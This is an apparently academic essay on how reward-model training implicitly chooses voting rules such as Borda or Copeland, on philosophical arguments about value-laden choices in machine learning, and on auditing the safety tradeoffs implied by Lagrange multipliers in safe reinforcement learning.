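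This method covers two groups and requires each applicant's group membership at the moment of decision. That is a serious obstacle in American hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Han and colleagues' dial doesn't require group membership after training, which may make it easier to use in such settings. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who turned the dial to close a racial gap could also be breaking the law.

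## How preference training settles disagreement between people

A fairness constraint compares groups that a developer has defined, but reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers without any record of who made each choice. The developer therefore never has to say how much each person or group counts. Raters still disagree about which answers are better, and training has to combine their choices into one score per answer.

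### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual formula for turning two scores into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, a rater prefers y to z with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 55 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, the best fit gives A a 55% chance of being chosen, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(55/45), or about 0.20 points. If 99 of them prefer A, the gap is about 4.6 points.

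The formula has no weights for people. Each comparison adds one term to the total that training minimizes, and all terms count equally. Equal weighting makes sense if all raters are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, as when they check arithmetic, because more data reduces the effect of those mistakes. But a split of 55 to 45 looks the same in the data whether 100 people were unsure or two camps held firm and opposite views.

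### The Borda result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, preference training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this training to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

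The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a reward function that can give each response any score. The slope of the training loss with respect to one response's score is the sum, over all its rivals, of its predicted win rate minus its actual win rate. At the best fit this slope is zero, so the response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. A response with a higher score has higher predicted win rates and therefore a higher total, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins.

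Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If every rater compares every pair, A wins 110 comparisons, B wins 145 and C wins 45. B therefore gets the highest score, although A beats both of its rivals by 55 to 45. The best fit puts B about 0.53 points above A, and A about 0.99 above C:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
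|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three shares, so the fit matches the totals and scores B above A, even though A wins their direct comparison. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of B over A by about 200.

B is still a reasonable choice, because no rater ranks it last and 45 rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring widely acceptable responses, and report the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

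Whether B is better than A depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose 55% of raters like A best, and the other 45% like B best and A least. If each rater values her favourite response at 1 and her least favourite at 0, A's average value is 0.55. If A's supporters value B at 0.9, B's average is 0.945. If they value it at 0.1, B's average is 0.505, and A is better by this measure. Raters make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from data of this kind, however much there is.

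### Which responses raters compare

If the developer removes C from the example, raters compare only A with B, and A wins by 55 to 45. The developer's choice of which responses to compare has decided the outcome, since no rater has changed their mind about either one.

The developer can get this result without removing C entirely. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, and a response's Borda score is its average win rate against a randomly drawn rival. In the example, B wins only if C makes up more than 10% of the responses drawn.

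Language models tend to write the same answer in slightly different forms, which can affect this percentage. Suppose a developer samples 20 answers to a prompt, each a version of A, B or C, with only one version of C. The versions of A then score highest. If the model produces three more paraphrases of C, C's share of the answers rises from 5% to about 17%, and the versions of B score highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This makes the scores robust to near-duplicates, but someone has to choose how to measure closeness.

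How developers prepare the data can also change the voting rule. They often collect several opinions on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to these majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so this seemingly minor clean-up makes A the winner.

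Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of A's 55 supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 109 and A wins with 110. Misreporting may matter less in practice than in an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider it less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner.

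### Who the raters are and what they are told

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most say no, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

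Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes, the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student, and reading it leaves everyone else 1 unit worse off. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 1.2 units but loses 80% of the comparisons. If the company recruited mostly low-income raters, the same algorithm would favour mentioning it. The company's choice of raters therefore determines how much weight each group gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting the intensity of preferences instead could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

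The number of comparisons each person supplies also matters. Someone who completes 1,000 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who completes 100. In the contest between A and B alone, the minority would win if each of its 45 members completed over 22% more comparisons than each member of the majority. In an election, by contrast, every voter gets one ballot and can usually consider every candidate. Dai and Fleisig point out that raters in RLHF see only a small part of the possible responses, may not represent the wider population, and often work on prompts hand-picked by developers.

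Instructions can make raters judge against their own preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the instructions for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their version requires the assistant to be polite and friendly, and counts anything obnoxious as harmful. A rater who follows these instructions should therefore mark down blunt answers, even if she finds them more useful.

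They also tested reward models trained on both kinds of judgment with nothing to distinguish them. In the original data the prompt usually shows which instructions the rater had, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the other goal. They then tested the trained reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model, however, was no better than chance at predicting which answers to ordinary prompts people found more helpful. The share of comparisons collected under each set of instructions acts as a weight between the two goals, although no weight appears in the training formula.

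### What preference datasets contain

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the values in three datasets used to train language models. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five annotators then labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. When all five labelled the same 200 examples, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

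About 37% of the labelled examples fell under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge. Duty and accountability had 9.5%, civility and tolerance 7.6%, empathy and helpfulness 6.1%, and well-being and peace 5.9%. Only 3.1% concerned justice and the rights of humans and animals.

They next trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all three datasets. In a check of 500 results, people agreed with it 84% of the time. For the two largest categories and the smallest, it found:

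| Value | HH-RLHF, preferred answers | HH-RLHF, rejected answers | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent social and civic values. That is true of the datasets' subject matter, but the first two columns are almost identical, so the audit doesn't show which values the raters rewarded. A conversation about buying a slave counts under justice and rights whether the rater preferred an answer that objected or one that helped. In WebGPT Comparisons, the audit covered the first answer in each pair, whether or not the rater preferred it.

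The imbalance still matters, because a reward model with few comparisons on a subject has to extrapolate from comparisons on other subjects. A few raters may then determine how a chatbot discusses human rights. Obi and colleagues also found offensive answers among the preferred ones, including a joke in reply to a question about how to make society less beneficial to women. Each bad label has more influence when there are so few examples on a subject.

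### When the fit fails basic tests

Social choice theorists, who study group decisions mathematically, judge voting rules by axioms, or conditions that a good rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. Under Pareto optimality, if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. Under pairwise majority consistency, if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should return that ranking.

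Borda satisfies unanimity, since a response that everyone prefers to another wins more comparisons. It fails the second axiom, as the example with A, B and C shows. But a real reward model can't score each response independently, because it computes all the scores from the same parameters. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which each response has fixed numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that in this case Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods fail both axioms, even with complete rankings from every rater.

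An example with three answers illustrates their proof. The answers have detail levels of 2, 1 and 0 and clarity levels of 1, 1 and 0. A majority likes detail and cares even more about clarity, so it ranks the answers in the order listed. The minority dislikes detail and ranks them in reverse. The model that best fits these rankings scores answers by detail alone, with a weight of zero on clarity. Suppose someone then edits the third answer to be slightly clearer and slightly less detailed, and adds close copies of the other two. Everyone prefers the edited third answer to the original, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less detailed. The fitted model scores it lower because it has less detail. The edit is so small that getting this pair wrong adds very little to the total training loss.

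Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The linear case is a simplification because developers often train the features along with the scores, but Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites more encouraging results, one that RLHF respects majorities when each comparison has a single rater, and another that reweighting the Bradley-Terry formula can restore both axioms.

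More detailed features don't necessarily help. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if each rater is consistent. To match these shares, each response would have to score 0.69 points above the next, including the third above the first, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues prove that finer features reduce one source of error by distinguishing more responses, but can increase another by exposing more of these cycles. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

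### Other ways to combine preferences

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or apply different standards. In the test with mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, one version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to information missing from the data, compared with 11% for helpfulness labels alone. The method therefore detected the mixture even though the data did not record whether each label was for helpfulness or harmlessness.

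A developer can then train a language model on the low end of each range. Another version of the reward model, which ranked answers by the score at the lowest 1% of the range, scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of the jailbreak pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, down from 68.2%. This approach favours whoever would object most to a response. If it recovered the raters' values correctly in the example with A, B and C, it would choose B, the only response that nobody ranks last. The 1% is a new setting, and a lower value gives more power to the strongest objectors.

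*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that favours majorities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible responses, chosen so that no other set would beat it on average in head-to-head comparisons. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so A wins in the example whether or not C is present. In the circular case, each response gets a probability of one-third. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates this rule by having a language model compete against versions of itself.

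One experiment compared RLHF with the lottery method on a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours. When the options were red and blue, the model trained with RLHF learned to answer blue, the majority's favourite. Adding green, which no simulated rater liked best, made it switch to red. The model trained with the lottery method answered blue both times. When preferences were circular, the RLHF model settled on one colour, while the lottery model chose each about a third of the time. The experiment confirms that the Borda effect can occur in actual training, but choosing among three colours is much simpler than open-ended conversation.

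Halpern and colleagues report another argument for maximal lotteries. If raters nearly always choose the response they value more, the Borda winner's worst-case loss of average value is at least about twice the lottery's, and no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller loss than the lottery. But this guarantee only limits the worst-case loss, so the lottery can pick the response with the lower average value. When A's 55 supporters value B at 0.9, the lottery still picks A, however strongly the other 45 object. A's average value is then 0.55, compared with 0.945 for B.

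Another approach is to state the axioms first and then find a rule that meets them. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both of their axioms and two more, which require that a response most raters rank first comes first and that a winning response can't lose by gaining support. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that the reward model can place there without violating unanimity, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. It doesn't need full rankings, only which response in each pair the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous. It fails separability, which requires that if the rule produces the same ranking for two groups of raters, it also produces that ranking for the combined group.

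Developers can also postpone the choice of rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda and Copeland need only the share of raters who prefer each response in every pair. A developer could estimate these shares once and then compare different rules without collecting new data. Some rules need more information, such as raters' rankings for counting first choices, or a measure of intensity for protecting people with strong objections. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater, kept together, can be enough under some conditions, and that a rater's response time may also carry information about intensity.

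Some of the methods that Halpern and colleagues review avoid a single ranking by training several reward models for different parts of the population, or by adapting the language model to each user. These methods protect minority views better, but a developer has to decide how to divide people into groups, and personalization may reinforce what users already believe.

### Choosing a rule openly

Defenders of current practice can reply that every rule has defects. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that choosing any voting rule means trading some good properties for others, and Dai and Fleisig argue that the properties worth having depend on the decision. On this view, using Borda is not wrong in itself, but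 adopting it without saying so is. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) similarly write that machine learning systems often make collective decisions "implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". They list auditing learned voting rules and governing alignment objectives among the field's open problems.

The reply is convincing for the choice between A and B, since there is a good case for each. It is weaker when the result depends on chance in sampling, or when the fitted scores contradict a unanimous preference. A developer could publicly defend B as the compromise that nobody ranks last, but would find it much harder to defend B by saying that the model had produced three extra paraphrases of C.

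## Which of these choices are value judgments

Most of the choices described so far fall between two clear cases. A safety limit that a team has argued over for weeks is a value judgment. Few people would call adding three paraphrases one, even though it can change which answer a reward model scores highest. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1950s, which is whether a scientist can draw conclusions from evidence without deciding what matters.

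### Inductive risk

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, traces the best-known argument that they aren't to one Richard Rudner published in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson adapts Rudner's example: engineers should demand more evidence that a buckle is sound if it is for a seat belt than if it is for trousers. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such cases inductive risk. In machine learning, a program that detects people might be good enough at 70% accuracy if it switches on office lights, but it should be close to perfect if it stops a car.

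A short calculation shows how a standard of evidence contains a priority. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a cell in a blood sample is diseased. Missing a diseased cell does harm M, and a false alarm does harm F. Flagging the cell has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected harm of pM, so flagging is better when

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag every cell with a probability above 10%. If the two are equally bad, the cutoff should be 50%. A programmer who sets it at 20% has treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not she thought about it.

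Medical software also contains less obvious cutoffs. In some heart scans, blood looks lighter than muscle, and a program can estimate the volume of blood by counting the pixels above a certain brightness. The border is blurred, so a higher cutoff gives a smaller volume, and no principle of physics or medicine determines which cutoff is right. The choice of cutoff can change a borderline patient's diagnosis. A doctor who is afraid of missing an illness and a researcher who wants few false positives in a dataset could have good reasons to choose different cutoffs. People with different values have no such reason to disagree about how a program should alphabetize words.

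Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A low cutoff for "high risk" may keep people in jail who would have committed no further crime, while a high one may release people who go on to hurt someone. Biddle argues that these systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because people have to settle tradeoffs to build them. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, lists the stages where Biddle finds such tradeoffs, including framing the problem, selecting data, choosing a conception of fairness and deciding how much to disclose when the system is deployed.

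Inductive risk concerns mistakes, so it doesn't account for every priority in training. In the caution example, both curves are known exactly, but someone still has to choose x. Weights and limits would reflect priorities even with perfect information. The inductive risk argument applies more directly where training draws a conclusion from a sample, as in CRPO's safety check, which relies on a sampled estimate of cost.

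### Leaving the decision to someone else

Richard Jeffrey's 1956 paper is the usual source for the reply to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Johnson considers how this would apply to the COMPAS reoffending score. Its maker's guide for practitioners describes five steps and places the score in the first, assessment. Interpreting it and making a plan come later. A judge might use the score to decide on bail or who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a mistake has different consequences in each case.

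Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure, and that this hypothesis could be wrong too. Defenders of the reply answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Sterkenburg adds that philosophers usually misread Jeffrey, who described the probabilities-only view as one we "seem to have been driven to" and thought it had great difficulties.

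Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, emphasizes that people treat scientists as authorities. Scientists must therefore avoid being reckless or negligent about the effects of what they say, even when they express it as probabilities. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, often in ways that increase sentencing disparities.

The probabilities-only reply is reasonable for a classifier that reports accurate probabilities to someone who is free to choose a cutoff. It doesn't help much with a robot or a chatbot, which acts on its training without anyone setting a cutoff for each action. Johnson similarly argues that even if assigning probabilities could be value-free, most machine learning programs go on to classify people or things.

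Brown reports in *For Values in Science* that nearly all philosophers who study value-free science consider it untenable, although new defences of it appear regularly.

### Are learning algorithms value-laden in principle?

Johnson goes further than Rudner. Setting aside biased data and the ordinary failings of engineers, she argues that even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. Any set of data fits many different generalizations, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that the data don't supply. Defenders of value-free science would allow only assumptions that serve knowledge, such as the preferences for accuracy, simplicity and consistency that Thomas Kuhn listed in 1977. Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can cleanly separate these preferences from social values.

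Johnson argues that a technical preference is value-laden if an engineer has to appeal to a view about society to defend it. For example, Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with accepted ones, while some feminist philosophers favour novel theories because accepted ones have helped to hide the oppression of women. Choosing between consistency and novelty therefore requires a view about society.

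Johnson also argues that a preference can bring social values with it whatever the engineer's reasons. In 1992, US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Treating the male metabolism as standard was simple, but research twenty years later showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson applies this argument to the loss function in machine learning, the formula that measures how bad each error is during training. It is supposed to reflect real losses, and deciding which losses to count involves values.

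The Ambien example is weaker than it looks because the single dose depended on a false assumption about how bodies process the drug, and a researcher who cared only about the truth would have had reason to test it. It is better evidence that social habits influence which assumptions go untested.

Sterkenburg agrees that value judgments are inevitable in practice, but thinks some arguments for this conclusion are too hasty. The data leave a gap, but it doesn't follow that moral or political values must fill it. If David Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies learning from experience, then moral values can't justify it either. Engineers often fill the gap with beliefs about their subject. In 1989, when Yann LeCun and his colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits, they assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others.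 This is a claim about images, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Some learning rules also have a general justification. One standard rule considers a limited set of models and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are enough examples, and they are independent and come from the same source as future cases, the chosen model is provably very likely to be almost as accurate as the best in the set.

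But the digit network also involved choices that neither the evidence nor the theorem settled. A count of errors has no useful gradient, so LeCun's group minimized a squared error instead. They had to choose how to set the network's random starting parameters. Sterkenburg argues that such choices bring in practical considerations like convenience and computing time. He leaves open whether these considerations are values in the same sense as ethical ones. He also concedes that the stages of a project affect one another, so its social aims probably influence the design of the algorithm.

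Sterkenburg's account is more useful for comparing training methods, because it allows some choices to have good technical reasons. But a choice made for entirely technical reasons can still affect people. In MGDA, which moves only in directions that improve every objective, random starting parameters chosen for numerical convenience can determine the final balance between helpfulness and risk.

### Four senses of "value-laden"

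Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four things that people may mean when they call a choice value-laden, where the values in question are ones other than knowledge and truth:

- values justify the choice;
- values motivated the person who made it;
- somebody's values influenced it, perhaps without that person knowing;
- the choice affects something of value.

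Her example of the third is a mother who wants to save money and lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter. Her son picks the cutest. The mother's thrift influenced his choice, though he never thought about money. A bank manager who picks a model from a shortlist is in the same position as the son if an automated search has already discarded fairer models because of the weight it gave to accuracy.

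According to Ward, some disputes arise only because the two sides mean different things by "value-laden". A developer who kept a library's default may say she made no value judgment, meaning she had no moral motive, while a critic may say she did, meaning the default made the system riskier. Both can be right. In an earlier paper, Ward concludes that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as the claim that scientists need values to justify their standard of evidence, whatever their actual motives.

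### Three settings compared

A learning rate, or step size, can be a purely technical setting if training runs long enough, but it can shift the balance if training stops early. With equal weights and a start at x = 0, the caution example ends at x = 0.5 whether the step size is 0.1 or 0.2. The smaller size takes 18 steps to get within 0.01 of that point and the larger takes 8. If the developer stops after three steps, x is about 0.24 with the smaller size and 0.39 with the larger, and the implied weights on lost helpfulness are 0.76 and 0.61.

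CRPO's tolerance affects the balance between helpfulness and risk even in a long run. With a risk limit of 0.04, raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 moves the switching point from x = 0.78 to x = 0.70. This reduces the lost helpfulness from 0.60 to 0.49 but raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.09. The developer has a technical reason to allow some tolerance, because the convergence proof requires it. To justify choosing 0.05 over 0.01, she also has to explain why the extra helpfulness is worth the extra risk.

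A random seed is the number that determines a program's random draws. Suppose the seed sets the starting value of x, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the developer then runs MGDA, which leaves x unchanged. One seed might produce x = 0.3, which implies a weight of 0.7, and another might produce x = 0.8, which implies a weight of 0.2. Before the run, nobody has any reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8, so no values could justify or motivate that preference.

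Ward discusses a general argument of this kind, the randomizer reply, which holds that scientists could always avoid value-laden choices by flipping a coin. She finds that whether it succeeds depends on what "value-laden" means. Flipping a coin can remove values from a person's motives for picking one option over another, but it can't stop the choice from affecting people. It also removes the need to justify the option with values, but only because the person has given up justifying it at all. Values may still have influenced the decision to flip a coin, or be needed to justify it.

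The caution example shows why that decision matters. If x is random, the average lost helpfulness and the average risk are both one-third. If the developer sets x at 0.5, both are one-quarter. Leaving the balance to chance is worse on average for both objectives because each curve gets steeper towards its bad end. A developer who runs ten seeds and keeps the result she likes best is choosing the balance herself, and she needs a reason for her preference.

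| Sense of "value-laden" | Learning rate that changes only speed | Tolerance that shifts the balance | Random seed that shifts the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values are needed to justify it | Hardly, apart from the cost of computing | Yes | Not for the particular seed, but arguably for leaving the balance to chance |
| Values motivated it | Unlikely | Only if the developer thought about the tradeoff | Not for the particular seed |
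| Somebody's values influenced it | Possibly, through a budget or deadline | Possibly, through a default or a convention | Possibly, through the decision to use chance |
| It affects something of value | Very little | Yes | Yes |

### If every choice with effects counts, does the term mean anything?

Critics can object that almost any decision in training affects somebody, so calling a choice value-laden is uninformative. Ward has some sympathy with this objection. Sterkenburg quotes her as calling it "basically tautological" that choices affect things of value when errors would have practical consequences.

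The opening definition avoids part of the problem by requiring that reasonable options differ in their effects. But small differences in computing can add up. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that judging models in settings with abundant data and computing power works against environmental sustainability and privacy, and helps to centralize power. Ten extra steps on a laptop hardly matter, but a setting that doubles the length of a large training run may matter a lot. The objection is right if "value-laden" applies equally to both.

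Under a narrower test, based on Ward's sense of justification, a choice is a value judgment if the remaining options still favour different people or goals after the developer has given every technical reason. She can then defend her choice only by saying what matters more. In the BSO experiments, choosing a penalty of 30 over 5 needed such a defence, but choosing 30 over 40 did not. The size of a cost limit, the choice of a fairness criterion and the list of harms that count as unsafe are value judgments by this test. Adding the proportional term to a multiplier rule was not, to the extent that it reduced violations without lowering reward. The term "value judgment" is informative if people reserve it for choices that need this kind of defence.

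### Does a step that improves everything need a ranking?

Defenders of MGDA have a better objection. If a step makes a model both more helpful and less risky, someone who cares only about helpfulness and someone who cares only about risk should both approve of it, without having to know how the two goals compare.

This is correct when the alternative is to stay put and the list of objectives includes everything that matters. However, many steps usually improve every objective. In the earlier example of perpendicular gradients, MGDA improved both objectives equally fast, while equal weights improved one nine times as fast as the other. Everyone would accept either step over no step, but they could disagree about which to take.

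The same is true of where training ends. For the system that started at x = 3, every caution level from 0 to 1 would have been better on both objectives, and MGDA stopped at the most cautious of these. Every step was an improvement, which explains why the system left x = 3 but doesn't justify ending at 1 instead of 0.5.

### Can anyone judge what nobody foresaw?

If a developer's sample happens to contain a few extra paraphrases of one answer, it seems wrong to say she judged one group of raters to matter more than another. She didn't know the paraphrases would change the result, and perhaps nobody else did either.

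This objection is right about motives and often right about blame. A critic can accept it and still use Ward's distinctions to say that the choice was value-laden in its effects. "Value-laden choice" is therefore a better description than "value judgment" when the people involved couldn't reasonably have foreseen those effects.

But ignorance doesn't always excuse developers. Douglas requires scientists to be neither reckless nor negligent, and the same standard can apply to developers. What they ought to know changes as research accumulates. Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that training to the end can undo most of the benefit of a method meant to protect the worst-off group. Before anyone had measured this, a developer could train to the end without suspecting that it mattered. A developer who knows the result and still does so without checking the worst-off group has decided how much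 that group's errors matter, even if the code is the same.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several people contribute. A programmer may write the heart-scan component for a research study and set its cutoff to avoid false positives. A hospital's supplier may later build it into a diagnostic tool after checking only that it works as specified. The programmer didn't expect doctors to use it, and the supplier didn't know that the cutoff favored one kind of error over another. Neither decided that missing an illness was better than raising a false alarm, but the tool will apply that preference to borderline patients.

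## Measuring the priorities a method implies

The heart-scan tool's decisions put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching illness. Nobody chose that priority, but a hospital could measure it by comparing the tool's borderline decisions with what later happened to the patients. If a system was trained with a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier's final value is the rate at which loosening the constraint would improve the main objective. An auditor who can retrain the system can change one setting at a time and see which settings shift the balance. An auditor who has only a record of decisions and an estimate of how they affected people can work out which weights would justify those decisions.

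### Reading the multiplier as a price

To use a multiplier as evidence, an auditor needs the training log, the cost limit and the units of reward and cost. She first checks that the cost has settled at the limit and the multiplier has stopped changing. She then averages the multiplier over the last part of training and converts it to the original units. In the caution example with a risk limit of 0.04, she would get 4 units of lost helpfulness per unit of risk.

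In theory, the multiplier settles at the right value if it changes much more slowly than the policy, which can then adapt to each change. One way to check is to measure the tradeoff between reward and cost separately. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight simulated robot tasks and plotted reward against cost. The slope of the curve at a given cost is the extra reward available for one more unit of cost, and a converged multiplier should equal that slope. The whole study took 2,480 training runs, so few auditors will plot the full curve.

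Two cost limits are enough for a rough estimate, and this also works for methods without a multiplier, such as CRPO. With the plain multiplier update, the results of Spoor and colleagues imply these prices:

| Task | Limit 10: reward | Cost | Limit 25: reward | Cost | Reward gained per extra unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 | 0.98 |
| Pressing buttons | 0.47 | 7.78 | 5.59 | 26.73 | 0.27 |
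| Moving in a circle | 42.43 | 9.61 | 41.80 | 19.94 | None |

The same two limits imply a tradeoff rate of about 1 in the first task and no measurable tradeoff in the third. These are averages over ten runs that varied a lot, so the second decimal means little. In one case in the study, the multiplier is no guide to this rate because the policy's cost was far above the limit. With the PID update and a limit of 10, the robot in the goal task ended with an average cost of 27.5.

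A limit that has no effect on the policy has a multiplier of zero. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, set a cost limit of 25 on eight simulated tasks. On two of the tasks at the easiest level, even PPO, which ignored cost, averaged costs below the limit, at 15.0 and 20.2. A zero multiplier there would show only that this limit required no sacrifice, not that the developer thought safety worthless.

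### Units, caps and oscillation

Software often rescales rewards before training. The standard CRAX setup scales them by 0.1, so a multiplier of 0.5 in the log means 5 units of the original reward per unit of cost. The setup also normalizes the advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly training reinforces each action, and an auditor has to account for that too. Some rescaling is harmless. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, subtracts the multiplier times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides the result by the multiplier plus 1. With a multiplier of 4, the weights become 0.2 on reward and 0.8 on cost, so the ratio of cost to reward is still 4.

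Some methods cap the multiplier. To set the cap, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and chooses the largest one before average reward falls to 75% of its level without a penalty. This rule reflects a person's decision that safety may not reduce reward by more than a quarter in this test. In one task no multiplier met the rule, so the method used 0.3, which came closest. If a logged multiplier is at its cap, enforcing the limit may require a higher one. In these experiments the average multiplier peaked at less than half the cap, but the cap still mattered because it also sets how fast the multiplier changes.

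A multiplier that oscillates can be useless as evidence even if the average risk looks right. Suppose the risk limit in the caution example is 0.506 and the multiplier's learning rate is 16.2, which is far too high. The multiplier can then jump between 0 and 8 forever. At 0 the system chooses x = 0, with a risk of 1, and at 8 it chooses x = 0.89, with a risk of about 0.01. The average risk equals the limit, and the average multiplier is 4. But the correct multiplier for that limit is about 0.41, so an auditor who used the average would overstate it about tenfold. If she used the final value, she would get either 0 or 8, depending on when training stopped.

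Real oscillations are usually less regular, but they are common. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that multiplier methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and that oscillation noticeably alters their learning curves. The problem was worst in a method where a neural network sets a different multiplier for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a network generalizes between situations, which amplifies the oscillation. These methods also have no single exchange rate, so an auditor would have to list the rates by situation. If the rates were stable, the list could show where the robot gives up the most reward for safety.

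### Changing one setting at a time

A sensitivity sweep needs the training code and enough computing power to run it many times, but no multiplier. The auditor starts from a base configuration, changes one setting, retrains with several random seeds and plots the average reward against the average cost. She then returns to the base and changes the next setting. If a change raises reward at the same cost, anyone who cares about these two objectives can accept it. If it raises both reward and cost, it improves one objective at the expense of the other.

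CRAX makes such sweeps practical because it runs simulations up to 200 times as fast as comparable benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues swept the settings of several methods on three tasks: moving a simple robot to goals, using the robot to push a block to a goal, and reaching for a target with a two-part arm. They separated the settings that exist only to handle the constraint, such as the multiplier's learning rate, from those that any reinforcement learning run has.

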